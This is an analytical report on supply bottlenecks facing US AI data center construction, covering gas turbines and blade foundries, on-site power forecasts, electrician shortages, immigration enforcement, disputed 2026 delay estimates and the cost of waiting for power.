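Very few foundries can cast turbine blades at the size a power plant needs. Two American companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, lead the market, with smaller rivals such as Britain's Doncasters. The same companies cast blades for jet engines, so airlines and turbine makers compete for their output. Existing power plants also compete for it because they replace their hottest blades every few years. A turbine maker that wants to change foundries must first test the new castings, which can take more than a year. A buyer who switches turbine brands may therefore still depend on the same foundry.

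The usual coating is zirconia, a ceramic, containing about 8% yttria, an oxide of the metal yttrium. Without the yttria, the zirconia would change crystal structure as it heated and cooled, and the coating would crack off. China refines most of the world's yttrium and has required export licenses for it since 2025.

Each turbine needs little yttrium, though. If a large turbine has 30 square meters of coated surface and the coating is 0.3 millimeters thick, the ceramic weighs about 50 kilograms and contains 4 kilograms of yttria. Spraying wastes much of the powder, so a maker might use 10 kilograms of yttria per turbine. A hundred turbines would need about a ton, which a company could easily store. A maker that keeps no stock is seriously vulnerable to a loss of yttrium supply, but it can reduce that risk cheaply.

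### What filled the gap

Three firms hold 85% of the market, above the 50% threshold in Moran's test. But close substitutes also matter under the test, and data center developers have found several. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write in SemiAnalysis that getting around the limits on GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's output "proved far easier than many had feared." They credit Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and the engine makers Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä, among others. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts and had predicted the rise of these companies, so it has some interest in calling them a success.

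Other evidence suggests that the market has opened up. According to a ServerNews headline, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has passed Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders. xAI imported a gas plant, according to Epoch AI.

Some of the alternatives share the large turbines' problems. Aeroderivative turbines need blades from the same foundries. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, but at 35 megawatts each they would provide only about 2 gigawatts. Fuel cells need no blades, but Bloom's contain zirconia mixed with yttrium or a similar metal, scandium, and China controls exports of both. Piston engines need neither the foundries nor the coatings, so they are the safest choice for a buyer worried about a cutoff.

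Utilities find large turbines harder to replace because they plan to run a plant for decades and care more about its efficiency. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas power a year to the grid in 2026 and 2027. So the turbine shortage still affects AI indirectly, by keeping the grid short of power and pushing more developers to generate their own.

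### A count of 3% and a forecast of more than half

The same SemiAnalysis study predicts that on-site power will serve well over half of new US data centers from 2028. A count by the research firm Sightline Climate, reported in Latitude Media (2026), seems to conflict with that prediction. Of the 140 large data centers due to open worldwide in 2026, only 3% planned to rely solely on on-site power. More than half planned to use the grid, and a quarter had not disclosed a source.

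The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods, places and types of site. Sightline counted data centers worldwide that were due to open in 2026. The forecast covers only the United States, where the pressure is greatest, and starts in 2028, by which time Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US grid to have run out of spare capacity. The forecast also counts hybrid sites, which use both sources and include many of the largest projects, while Sightline's 3% leaves them out.

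Counting data centers also gives a different result from counting gigawatts. Suppose nine data centers of 100 megawatts use the grid and one of 2,000 megawatts makes its own power. On-site power then serves 10% of the data centers but 69% of the capacity:

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 9 × 100) ≈ 69%

Even a single site can be hard to classify. Sightline lists Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio as a hybrid, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the regional grid.

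The forecast for on-site power could still be wrong. It counts on-site power as whatever demand the grid can't meet, so it depends heavily on total demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect annual US data center additions to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, when they expect the grid to gain around 20 gigawatts of reliable capacity a year. If data centers got all of that capacity, 64 gigawatts, or 76% of the additions, would still need another source. That share would fall to 52% if additions reached only half the forecast, and to about 5% if they stayed at 21 gigawatts.

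The demand figure may be too high. Sightline found about 16 gigawatts of new capacity planned worldwide for 2026, less than SemiAnalysis expects in the United States alone, and only 5 gigawatts of it was under construction. The IEA estimates 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants by 2030, while SemiAnalysis forecasts that developers will buy more than 50 gigawatts of on-site equipment a year by 2029. Even if a third of that equipment were spare, the rest of a single year's purchases would exceed the IEA's highest estimate. On-site power will probably grow a lot, but it is much less certain that it will supply most new capacity by 2028.

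### What the substitutes cost

A campus that uses aeroderivative turbines with an efficiency of 38% burns 58% more gas than one with a combined-cycle plant at 60%. For a steady gigawatt, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units, the extra fuel costs about $115 million a year. That is a lot for a utility, but an AI company whose computers lose $11 million of value each day they sit idle would lose as much from a delay of ten or eleven days. Piston engines need less extra fuel because they are more efficient than small turbines.

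Reliability is harder to achieve. Engineers describe it in nines. Two nines means power is available 99% of the time, and five nines means 99.999%. The table shows how many machines, including spares, an off-grid 1-gigawatt campus would need if each machine worked 95% of the time and failed independently of the others.

| Target | 500 MW turbines | 35 MW turbines |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 (1,500 MW) | 34 (1,190 MW) |
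| 99.999% | 6 (3,000 MW) | 39 (1,365 MW) |

Small machines need far less spare capacity because each failure removes less power. But they can all fail together if the gas stops, and adding generators on the same pipeline does not prevent that.

Some AI companies have responded by accepting less reliability. Many of Meta's newer AI data centers aim for only 99% uptime and have no backup generators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost of backup generators at about $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for a 1-gigawatt campus, and think they would raise uptime only from 99% to about 99.9%. That would prevent 3.3 days of downtime a year, worth $36 million in lost computer value, so the generators would take 28 years to pay for themselves. But the same study suggests that a gigawatt can earn tens of billions of dollars a year. At $20 billion, those days would be worth $180 million and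 the generators would pay for themselves in under six years. Leaving them out makes more sense for training, which can resume from a saved copy, than for serving customers.

Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so a large plant in the United States generally needs an air permit before construction. Fuel cells have an advantage because they produce very little of this pollution. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, permits are easier to get in Texas, where many of the largest on-site plants are planned. In PJM, permitting caused 29% of schedule changes for power projects between January 2023 and January 2026, while supply chains caused 23%.

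Epoch AI notes that xAI ran turbines before it had permits for them. According to another ServerNews headline, the company, now part of SpaceX, faces a possible $6.1 million fine over the construction of a Mississippi data center, along with new litigation over gas turbines. The fine would equal the cost of leaving the computers on a 1-gigawatt campus idle for about half a day, and a court order to shut down the turbines would cost far more.

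Finally, the gas has to reach the site. At 38% efficiency, a 1-gigawatt campus burns about 210 million cubic feet a day, roughly a tenth of what a large interstate pipeline carries. A site next to such a pipeline may need only a short connection, if other customers haven't already reserved the capacity. Elsewhere the developer needs a longer pipeline, which requires permits and negotiations with landowners, and loses much of the time saved by avoiding the grid.

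### The five questions for gas turbines

Three firms make most large gas turbines, and even fewer specialized foundries make the blades inside them. But for a developer who needs power quickly, the relevant market includes every machine that can power a data center from gas, and that market is much less concentrated.

A buyer who lost a large turbine order today would probably have to wait until at least 2028, and perhaps 2031, to get a replacement. A small turbine could be running within two years, and an engine or fuel cell possibly sooner. The foundries that cast turbine blades would take longer to replace than any turbine maker's assembly plant, because a new foundry would have to master single-crystal casting and then pass its customers' tests.

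The United States, Germany and Japan have jurisdiction over the three main makers, and the two leading foundries are American. Acting together, these governments could withhold large turbines from another country, as Western governments have done in past embargoes. It would be harder to stop AI data centers there, because they could run on engines or a coal-fired grid.

A large gas turbine can power a city as well as an AI data center. Data center operators make up about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers. Their share of recent demand may be much higher, since Epoch AI attributes 65% of Siemens Energy's latest orders to AI.

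The supply of large turbines limits how fast utilities can build gas plants, but the transformers that connect those plants to the grid also take three to four years to arrive. Even an unlimited supply of turbines would not by itself open many plants sooner. At data centers, more large turbines would mainly lower the cost of power, because developers who can't get them are already buying substitutes.

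## Electricians and other skilled trades

Skilled workers have to install, connect and test the equipment a developer buys. American contractors have trouble finding enough of these workers, especially electricians. The shortage differs from shortages of transformers and turbines because no outside supplier controls the workers, although governments decide which foreigners may work on a site.

### Who builds a gigawatt campus

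The table lists the main trades, with typical training times.

| Trade | Work | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Installs cable, switchgear and backup power | Apprenticeship of 4–5 years |
| Line worker | Builds the lines that connect the site to the grid | Apprenticeship of 3–4 years |
| Pipefitter | Builds the cooling loops | Apprenticeship of 4–5 years |
| Welder | Joins pipes and steel frames | Months for simple work, years for high-grade pipe |
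| Commissioning technician | Tests whether all the systems work together | Usually several years in a related job first |
| Transformer winder | Winds copper coils in a factory | On the job |

Electrical work is the largest part of building a data center. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, from the IBEW, the main American electricians' union, cites an estimate that it takes 45% to 70% of a typical construction budget. Commissioning, the final testing of a site's systems, takes far fewer people, but Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, lists commissioning specialists among the workers in short supply. They deliberately cut the power, for example, to check that the batteries and generators take over. Because this testing comes last, a shortage of specialists can leave an otherwise finished campus idle.

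Each day, 7,000 tradespeople and other construction workers come to the Stargate campus in Abilene, according to its developer, Crusoe (w.media, *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*). The campus is 1.2 gigawatts, so that is about 5,800 workers per gigawatt. Rosendin, the electrical contractor, has had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak, or 1,500 per gigawatt (Bernstein 2026, *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*).

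Other figures are lower. ThinkSet, a consulting firm's magazine, gives a typical peak of 1,500 to 3,000 workers for large data centers and up to 4,000 for the biggest. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) predicted a peak of 5,000 at its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta has since expanded the plan to 5 gigawatts, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* now gives a figure of 7,500 construction jobs, or 1,500 per gigawatt. When a campus opens in stages, the same crews can move from one building to the next, so the peak depends on the schedule as well as the size.

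Construction takes two to three years or slightly longer. Epoch AI dates the start of work at Abilene to the second quarter of 2024 and projected that it would finish in the third quarter of 2026. Two other Stargate sites in Texas started in the third quarter of 2025 and should finish at the end of 2028.

Few places have enough skilled workers nearby to build a large AI data center. The labor market consultancy Chmura tested how one local workforce would cope with a peak demand of 750 construction workers and found about ten trades under pressure, including electricians and pipefitters. The data center project in Abilene, Texas, needed nine times as many workers, and the electrical contractor Rosendin brought in people from 37 states.

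### Unfilled jobs and workers "needed"

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job as open if it is unfilled and the employer is actively recruiting. *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026) reports that construction had 259,000 open jobs, or 3% of the total, on the last day of October 2026. That was 32% more than a year earlier but 16.5% fewer than in September, so a single month's figure is not very reliable. The bureau has no stake in a high number, but its count covers every kind of construction job, and many would be open for a few weeks even in a healthy market.

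In a more widely quoted estimate, the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors said in January 2026 that the construction industry needed 349,000 net new workers that year and would need 456,000 in 2027. Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026) describes the model, which converts each $1 billion of expected growth in construction spending into about 3,450 jobs and also accounts for current openings, unemployment and expected retirements. The result is the number of people who would have to join the industry during the year to balance the supply of workers with demand, not a count of empty positions. Adding it to the 259,000 would count some jobs twice.

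The estimate is also a poor guide to data centers because it covers all construction, and most of the 349,000 workers would replace people who retire. ABC had earlier forecast a need for 499,000 workers in 2026 (Raffetto, 2025, *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers by 2025*). It cut that forecast by 30% because it expected very little growth in total construction spending, even though the AI boom was continuing.

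A third kind of evidence comes from a survey of contractors by the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), another trade group, and the training organization NCCER. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) reports the answers of 1,830 respondents. Of the firms with openings for electricians, 81% had difficulty filling them, the highest share for any craft. Labor shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, and waits for electrical equipment at 29%. Labor also seems to have been scarcer than equipment at Abilene, where Rosendin's president recalls gear sitting on site until electricians were available.

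Only 28% of the firms in the survey had worked on a data center in the past year, though, so the delay figures are mostly about other buildings. Some of the answers had also improved since 2025, with the share of firms reporting labor delays falling from 45% to 42% and the share that found applicants unqualified falling from 57% to 50%. These declines are somewhat at odds with AGC's conclusion that shortages remain acute largely because of data centers. That conclusion could still be true of electricians if other trades had become easier to hire.

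All of these groups benefit from a high figure. ABC wants a new visa system for foreign workers, and AGC wants more public money for training as well as legal ways to hire from abroad. NCCER's business is training. The staffing firm Kelly, which published its own shortage report, earns its money by supplying workers. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) covers Kelly's report.

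Still, the labor shortage is real. Contractors laid off only 99,000 workers in August 2026, the fewest in any month since the government series began in 2000, according to Glass Magazine's *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August* (2026). Employers would probably lay off more workers if they expected to replace them easily.

### Triple pay in Abilene

Wages are better evidence of a shortage than surveys because employers have to pay them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG of the dozen states where developers are building the most data centers. The weekly earnings of electricians, plumbers and cooling technicians in those states grew by almost 7% a year from early 2024 to early 2026, compared with about 4% for all industries nationally. Across the country, pay rose 6.7% in the year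 to early 2026 at electrical contractors that work on nonresidential buildings and 2.6% at those that wire homes.

Data center developers also pay for overtime, travel, meals and housing. A master electrician in Abilene told CNBC that data centers paid at least triple what local contractors could, and that one local company had lost 42 workers in a day. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), which summarizes the CNBC report, notes that the pay comparison comes from this one account.

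AI companies can afford such offers. Construction workers below supervisor level earned an average of $38.73 an hour in April 2026 (EnergyNow, 2026). Doubling that pay for 5,800 workers on ten-hour days would cost about $2.2 million a day, or $560 million over 250 working days. If each idle day costs a 1-gigawatt campus $11 million in lost computer value, opening 51 days sooner would cover the raise.

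It is less clear whether higher pay increases the number of workers. In *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green 2026), Macrina Wilkins, who directs market research at AGC, argues that it only moves them between employers. Government data cited by Osmonbekov suggest this is too pessimistic. In the year to November 2026, specialty contractors on nonresidential buildings added 80,600 jobs, while those that work on homes lost 27,800. Even if everyone who left homebuilding moved to nonresidential contractors, they would fill only about a third of the new jobs. The other workers came from elsewhere in construction or from outside the industry. However, these figures don't distinguish master electricians from new helpers, who are much easier to find.

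To measure the boom's effect on employment, Goldman Sachs economists compared growth since 2022 in construction jobs exposed to data centers with the trend in construction as a whole. They estimate that these jobs were 319,000 above trend, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The figure is not a headcount of people on data center sites, and it could rise if homebuilders cut jobs and pulled down the trend. It also doesn't measure a shortage, because employers filled these jobs.

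### Why training takes years

An apprentice electrician who starts now will qualify in 2030 or 2031, after most of the campuses under construction have opened. Apprentices do useful work long before they qualify, but qualified electricians have to supervise them, and many states limit the number of apprentices per qualified electrician. Contractors therefore can't hire thousands of beginners at once.

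Most states also require electricians to hold a license, while a few leave licensing to cities and counties. These rules exist because bad wiring kills people, but a license from one state is not always valid in another, which makes it harder to move crews quickly to a place like Abilene.

About a fifth of electricians are over 55, according to ABC. If they all retire within ten years, the trade will lose about 2% of its workforce annually, and training programs will have to replace those retirees before the workforce can grow.

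Workers and unions also have to consider what happens after the boom. Meta's Louisiana campus will support 7,500 jobs during construction but only 1,000 afterwards. In its magazine, IBEW recalls how its Local 995 in Louisiana trained 1,000 nonunion electrical workers for a large project called Riverbend, then abandoned them. They became the core of a nonunion workforce that cut Local 995's share of the local market from about 90% to 3%. The union advises members not to neglect their ordinary customers for "too-good-to-be-true" jobs.

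### Immigration and the raid in Georgia

Wilkins estimates that foreign-born workers hold about a third of construction trade jobs. The share is probably lower among licensed electricians, but electricians can't start work on a campus until other workers have poured the concrete and put up the buildings.

In AGC's survey, 29% of firms reported some effect from immigration enforcement over the previous six months. 12% said workers had left or failed to show up because of actual or rumored enforcement, and 16% said their subcontractors had lost workers. Green reports that the share of firms affected was 42% in the South, where several of the fastest-growing data center markets are.

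Between 2008 and 2013, immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce in some counties. KPMG found that those counties built fewer homes, and that the price of a new home of the same quality rose 12% to 17% within three years. Construction wages did not rise, which suggests that builders mostly cut back instead of competing for American workers. AI companies would be less likely to cut back, because they can pay much more.

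A battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Georgia is the clearest case of a project that stopped because it lost its workers. On September 4, 2025, federal agents raided the site and detained about 475 people. More than 300 were South Koreans, many of whom had come to install and test the production machinery. Some had entered on short-term business visas or under a visa waiver program, and there was disagreement about whether those rules allowed the work. South Korea flew most of its detained citizens home a week later. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected a delay of at least two to three months and said that most of the people who could replace them were not in the United States.

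Hyundai could have found other electricians nearby if it had paid enough, but people who already knew these particular machines were much harder to find. The same problem could arise with large transformers and gas turbines, because their makers often send their own engineers to supervise installation. The US government later confirmed that South Koreans could use short-term business visas and the visa waiver program to install equipment for Korean investments. This change in how officials applied the rules removed much of the problem.

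### Modules, academies and traveling crews

Prefabrication moves work from the campus to a factory, where workers mount breakers, cables and controls on a frame. Electricians at the site then connect the finished module. Rosendin, through a subsidiary, supplied 60% of Abilene's electrical infrastructure this way. If the modules had cut site labor by the same 60%, Rosendin would have needed 4,500 craft workers without them instead of 1,800. The actual reduction must have been smaller, because crews still had to place, connect and test each module.

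The factory also needs workers, but it can train each of them for a few repeated tasks and keep them employed between projects. Prefabrication therefore reduces the need for fully trained electricians more than it reduces total labor. Abilene still needed 1,800 craft workers for the electrical work.

Company-funded training costs little compared with other AI spending. Meta is spending $115 million on an academy that it runs with ABC, and Construction Digital's *How Meta’s Hyperion Expansion is Boosting US Construction* reports that graduates are guaranteed a job. At an assumed $20,000 per person, the money would train 5,750 people, about as many as Abilene needs per gigawatt. But a short course produces helpers, not qualified electricians. A company that pays for a full apprenticeship also risks losing the worker to a competitor that offers more, so each company has a reason to let others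 do the training.

Kelly recommends recruiting workers from telecommunications and utility grid operations. This might help a developer staff one site, but utilities need those workers to build the grid connections that data centers are waiting for.

Foreign crews could arrive sooner than apprentices could qualify. However, the H-2B, the main American visa for temporary manual work outside farming, has a basic limit of 66,000 a year across all industries, though the government often adds more. Foreign electricians would also have to meet state licensing rules. Developers rely on crews from other states because they face fewer obstacles, but when electricians move to Texas, other states have fewer of them.

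### Who could withhold the workers

The United States has hundreds of thousands of electricians, so a foreign state could hardly turn this bottleneck into a chokepoint. But a state has some control over its own specialists abroad. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Foxconn had recalled more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians from its iPhone factories in India, while officials in Beijing were discouraging technology transfer there. A similar recall could delay an American project that depended on Chinese machinery. It would do little damage to an AI campus with equipment from American, European, Japanese or Korean companies, unless several of their governments acted together.

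The host government has more power over the workforce. In the US, the federal government can refuse visas or raid building sites, and a state can tighten its licensing rules. But licensing rules affect work on hospitals and homes as well as data centers, and raids mostly remove workers who lack legal status. A government that wants to slow AI construction has more precise tools, such as permits.

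A strike by electricians could stop work on a campus without any government action. Strikes would be unlikely to stop many campuses at once, because only about a tenth of American construction workers belong to a union and local agreements expire at different times. Most agreements between IBEW's local branches and contractors also require unresolved disputes to go to a joint council for a binding decision. If a strike threatened national health or safety, the president could ask a court to suspend it for 80 days. Local unions have bargaining power when a developer is in a hurry, but they would normally use it to get better pay, which AI companies can easily afford.

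## How much the shortages delay AI data centers

The shortages may limit total computing capacity, or they may only make data centers more expensive, since AI companies can pay far more than other buyers for a transformer or a turbine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists energy bottlenecks among the things that could slow AI progress before 2030. Research firms that track construction disagree about whether such a slowdown had begun in 2026.

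### The dispute over 2026

Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, tracks data centers larger than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. In early 2026 its list had 777 sites with 190 gigawatts of planned capacity. About 140 of them worldwide, with 16 gigawatts, were due to open that year. The firm checked the announced dates against permits, grid connection schedules and construction work, and found that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction. The other 11 had only been announced, and a large data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was late, and the firm predicted that 30% to 50% would be late in 2026.

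Bloomberg used these figures in April, and within days other outlets were writing that half of US data centers faced delay or cancellation. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that the firm behind the figures had recorded nine cancellations. More projects may be dead than that count shows, because Olivia Wang, who wrote the study, told Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Wang still expected 2026 to beat the record of nearly 6 gigawatts set in 2025. If half of the 16 gigawatts slipped, the remaining 8 would be about a third more than the 2025 total.

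SemiAnalysis replied in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), which describes a forecast built site by site from local filings, utility records and satellite images. SemiAnalysis treats a project as speculative until it has at least two of three things: land, a source of power and approved permits. On this basis, it forecast that US data centers would add 21 gigawatts in 2026.

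They object that the lower count misses most real construction, since the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts themselves. They also object that it includes projects that were never going to open in 2026. For example, a developer announced that the first 300 megawatts of its 5-gigawatt Data City campus would start that year, but satellite images show no work there. Counting that capacity as delayed therefore provides little evidence about transformer shortages.

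The first objection is strong, and Sightline Climate's own figures support it. With 5 gigawatts under construction, another 3 would have to go from announcement to operation in about ten months for even 8 to open. The 2025 total also looks low. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added 3.8 gigawatts worldwide in the year to October 2025, according to ServerNews' *AWS пытается удержать свою облачную корону, наращивая мощности ЦОД* (2026). That is nearly two-thirds of Sightline Climate's 2025 count for the whole industry. The list excludes smaller sites and anything announced before 2024, which probably explains much of the gap.

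SemiAnalysis's own forecast is harder to check, because the firm sells a competing dataset and keeps part of its method private. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that the forecast had barely changed in six months, but that doesn't show that it is accurate. They also count their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of 2026 as a success. In June, that prediction could only match the company's own target, because the year-end result was not yet known.

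Later coverage added no new evidence. Sightline Climate renamed itself Currence in June, and in July *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the February figures under the new name.

### What opened in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a full count of 2026 completions yet. The best partial count is in Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), which uses facility records from the data firm Aterio. US data centers added 8.5 gigawatts in 2025 and 2.2 in the first quarter of 2026. In May, Goldman Sachs expected another 11.5 by the end of the year, for a 2026 total of 13.7. To reach SemiAnalysis's 21 gigawatts, developers would have had to open 6.3 a quarter from April on, nearly three times the first-quarter pace.

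The two forecasts may differ mainly in how much lateness they assume. Historically, only 72% of data centers due within a year opened on time, and Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to do so. If the 11.5 gigawatts are what remains after that discount, the full schedule for 2026 was:

2.2 + (11.5 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 21 GW

SemiAnalysis would then be expecting nearly everything to open on schedule, though the match could be a coincidence. Goldman Sachs also gives 13.6 gigawatts as the amount *scheduled* for 2026, so it isn't clear whether the total already includes the discount.

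Spending figures suggest a number closer to the lower forecast. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) reports Census data showing that this spending, which excludes servers, rose 73% in a year. If completions had risen as fast, they would have gone from 8.5 gigawatts to 14.7. That is probably a little high, since spending comes before completion and part of the rise is inflation.

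Company accounts show small delays. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest cloud and AI spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, or 3%, because of late "third party capacity deliveries."

The United States therefore probably added around 14 gigawatts in 2026, which would be a record and about 60% more than in 2025. Demand still exceeded supply. Only 1.4% of data center capacity in the main markets was vacant in the first half of the year (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company could not meet all its 2026 demand (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). By November, AWS had largely sold out its 2027 capacity, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. The shortage of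 power equipment is only part of the reason. Higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's spending in 2026, so computer parts were scarce too.

### Epoch AI's case for months, not years

In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power would not substantially slow American AI, because a company willing to buy the chips for a frontier data center would also pay extra to get power quickly. The chips cost about ten times as much as the power, so even if electricity tripled in price, it would still cost much less than the chips.

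Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) broadly supports this premise. It projects spending of $494 billion on computing hardware in 2026, almost 13 times the $39 billion projected for new power. But it also projects $232 billion for data center buildings, which presumably include much of the electrical equipment. Computing hardware costs less than twice as much as buildings and power combined. The premise still holds because the scarcest items, such as large transformers, are a tiny part of a building's cost.

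The next premise is that enough power is available. Epoch AI assumes that US AI data centers will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, above its usual range of 30 to 80, and considers three sources for it.

| Source | Potential by 2030 | Discount for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Over 200 GW of turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone | Grid planners count on about 80% |
| Solar | 200 GW, at 2024's rate of 40 GW a year | Divide by five, to 40 GW |
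| Flexible demand | 76 GW if data centers cut their use by 0.25%, 126 GW if they cut it by 1% | None applied |

A new solar farm can wait five to seven years for a grid connection, but Epoch AI thinks a data center that brings its own solar power and agrees to use less power at peak times could start in about two years. It concludes that power bottlenecks will add "months — but not years" to construction.

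### Dependable power and rival buyers

A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce, while its dependable capacity is the amount grid planners can count on when supply is tightest. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 gigawatts of solar power and another 20 of batteries each year, but only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity from all sources, rising to around 20 by 2030. Solar farms all produce at the same hours, so as more are built, the tightest hours move into the evening and each new farm adds less dependable capacity. In some congested parts of Texas, planners count none of new solar's capacity as dependable. Epoch AI discounts its solar figure, but a fixed discount will overstate solar's dependable capacity as more is built.

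Other buyers want the same equipment. The 200 gigawatts of turbines are for the whole world, and the United States accounts for 20% to 40% of the makers' revenue. The same share of the turbines would be 40 to 80 gigawatts, or 32 to 64 after the reliability discount. If AI companies obtained half of this and half of the 40 gigawatts of solar, they would have 36 to 52 gigawatts, well short of 100. Adding 76 gigawatts of flexible demand brings the total to between 112 and 128. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on flexible demand, the least tested of the three.

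The conclusion also depends on how much power AI needs. If annual additions rise steadily from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, US data centers of all kinds will add more than 260 gigawatts in five years. Epoch AI's three sources could not cover that. Epoch AI mentions estimates of around 250 gigawatts but doubts them.

### Flexible demand

Flexible data centers can use the grid capacity that sits idle outside the worst hours of the year. The estimate of 76 gigawatts spreads the 0.25% cut over about 85 hours. For a campus that runs at a steady gigawatt, the average cut is:

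8,760 GWh × 0.25% ÷ 85 hours ≈ 0.26 GW

The campus would lose about a quarter of its grid power for the equivalent of three and a half days a year. It could pause some training runs, or keep every computer on by using batteries or generators.

Since July 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has offered to connect a site at its full requested size if ERCOT can order it to cut back when lines are overloaded, for example from 150 megawatts to 100. ERCOT relaxes the limit as new lines open. A site with its own new generators can connect 1,000 megawatts of computers if it never draws more than, say, 100 megawatts from the grid. Outside Texas, Google has agreed to reduce demand at data centers in Indiana and Tennessee.

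PJM has had more trouble. It proposed that data centers could avoid certain charges by accepting power cuts in emergencies, and that it would make cuts compulsory if too few volunteered. Data center companies objected that existing customers faced no such obligation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow progress. Epoch AI itself notes that nobody knows how well flexibility would work at close to 100 gigawatts.

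SemiAnalysis also forecasts that the grid will have no spare capacity at peak demand by 2027. This doesn't rule out flexible data centers, which would draw less power at those times.

A more serious difficulty is that a flexible campus still needs a substation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the two-year delays in promised grid connections to waits for large transformers and high-voltage breakers, and sometimes to line upgrades. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for a bushing used with tap changers, a small part that can hold up an entire transformer. A campus that depends on one of these connections is delayed by years. But Epoch AI's claim is about the whole country, and a company that moves its chips to another site loses less time than the original campus.

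### What a month is worth

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, put a price on waiting. They value an hour of lost time on one AI chip, Nvidia's H100, at its rental price of $2.40, since a company that can't earn that much from the chip should rent it out. A data center with 100,000 of these chips needs about 131 megawatts, so a gigawatt supports about 763,000 of them. In an average month of 730 hours, they would earn:

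763,000 × $2.40 × 730 ≈ $1.3 billion

Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, an investment newsletter by occamedge, estimates that a gigawatt brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year and that each month's delay costs $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion. If SemiAnalysis's "tens of billions" a year means $20 billion or more, that is at least $1.7 billion a month.

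These figures probably overstate the loss. A campus that opens a month late may also close a month late, so some of the revenue is only postponed. A developer that learns of the delay early enough can send the chips elsewhere or buy newer ones later. A cautious estimate counts only the value that $20 billion of computers would lose while idle, about $330 million a month.

For comparison, *Tracking Trillions* assumes that a gigawatt of new power costs about $2.5 billion. The table shows how much sooner the campus would have to open to justify paying 50% ($1.25 billion) more for that power.

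| Measure of a month's delay | Value per month | Time saved to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Computers losing value | $0.33 billion | 3.8 months |
| occamedge's estimate | $0.7–0.9 billion | 1.4–1.8 months |
| Chip rental | $1.3 billion | About 4 weeks |
| Revenue of $20 billion a year | $1.7 billion | About 3 weeks |

Newkirk and colleagues use the rental value to compare four ways of powering a data center: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant, and two off-grid designs that combine solar panels with batteries. One solar design distributes alternating current and the other direct current, which avoids some losses and equipment. For each location they calculate:

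speed-adjusted cost = (equipment + operation + computing lost while waiting) ÷ energy delivered

The model discounts both costs and energy by 7% a year. Grid power is usually cheapest, but once the價value of computing lost while waiting for power is counted, solar panels and batteries on direct current are cheapest in 85% of US locations. The model assumes these systems take two years to build, compared with about four years for gas and two and a half to five for a grid connection. In West Texas such a system costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. For a steady gigawatt, the difference is about $1.9 billion a year, but starting a year earlier is worth $16 billion in chip rental.

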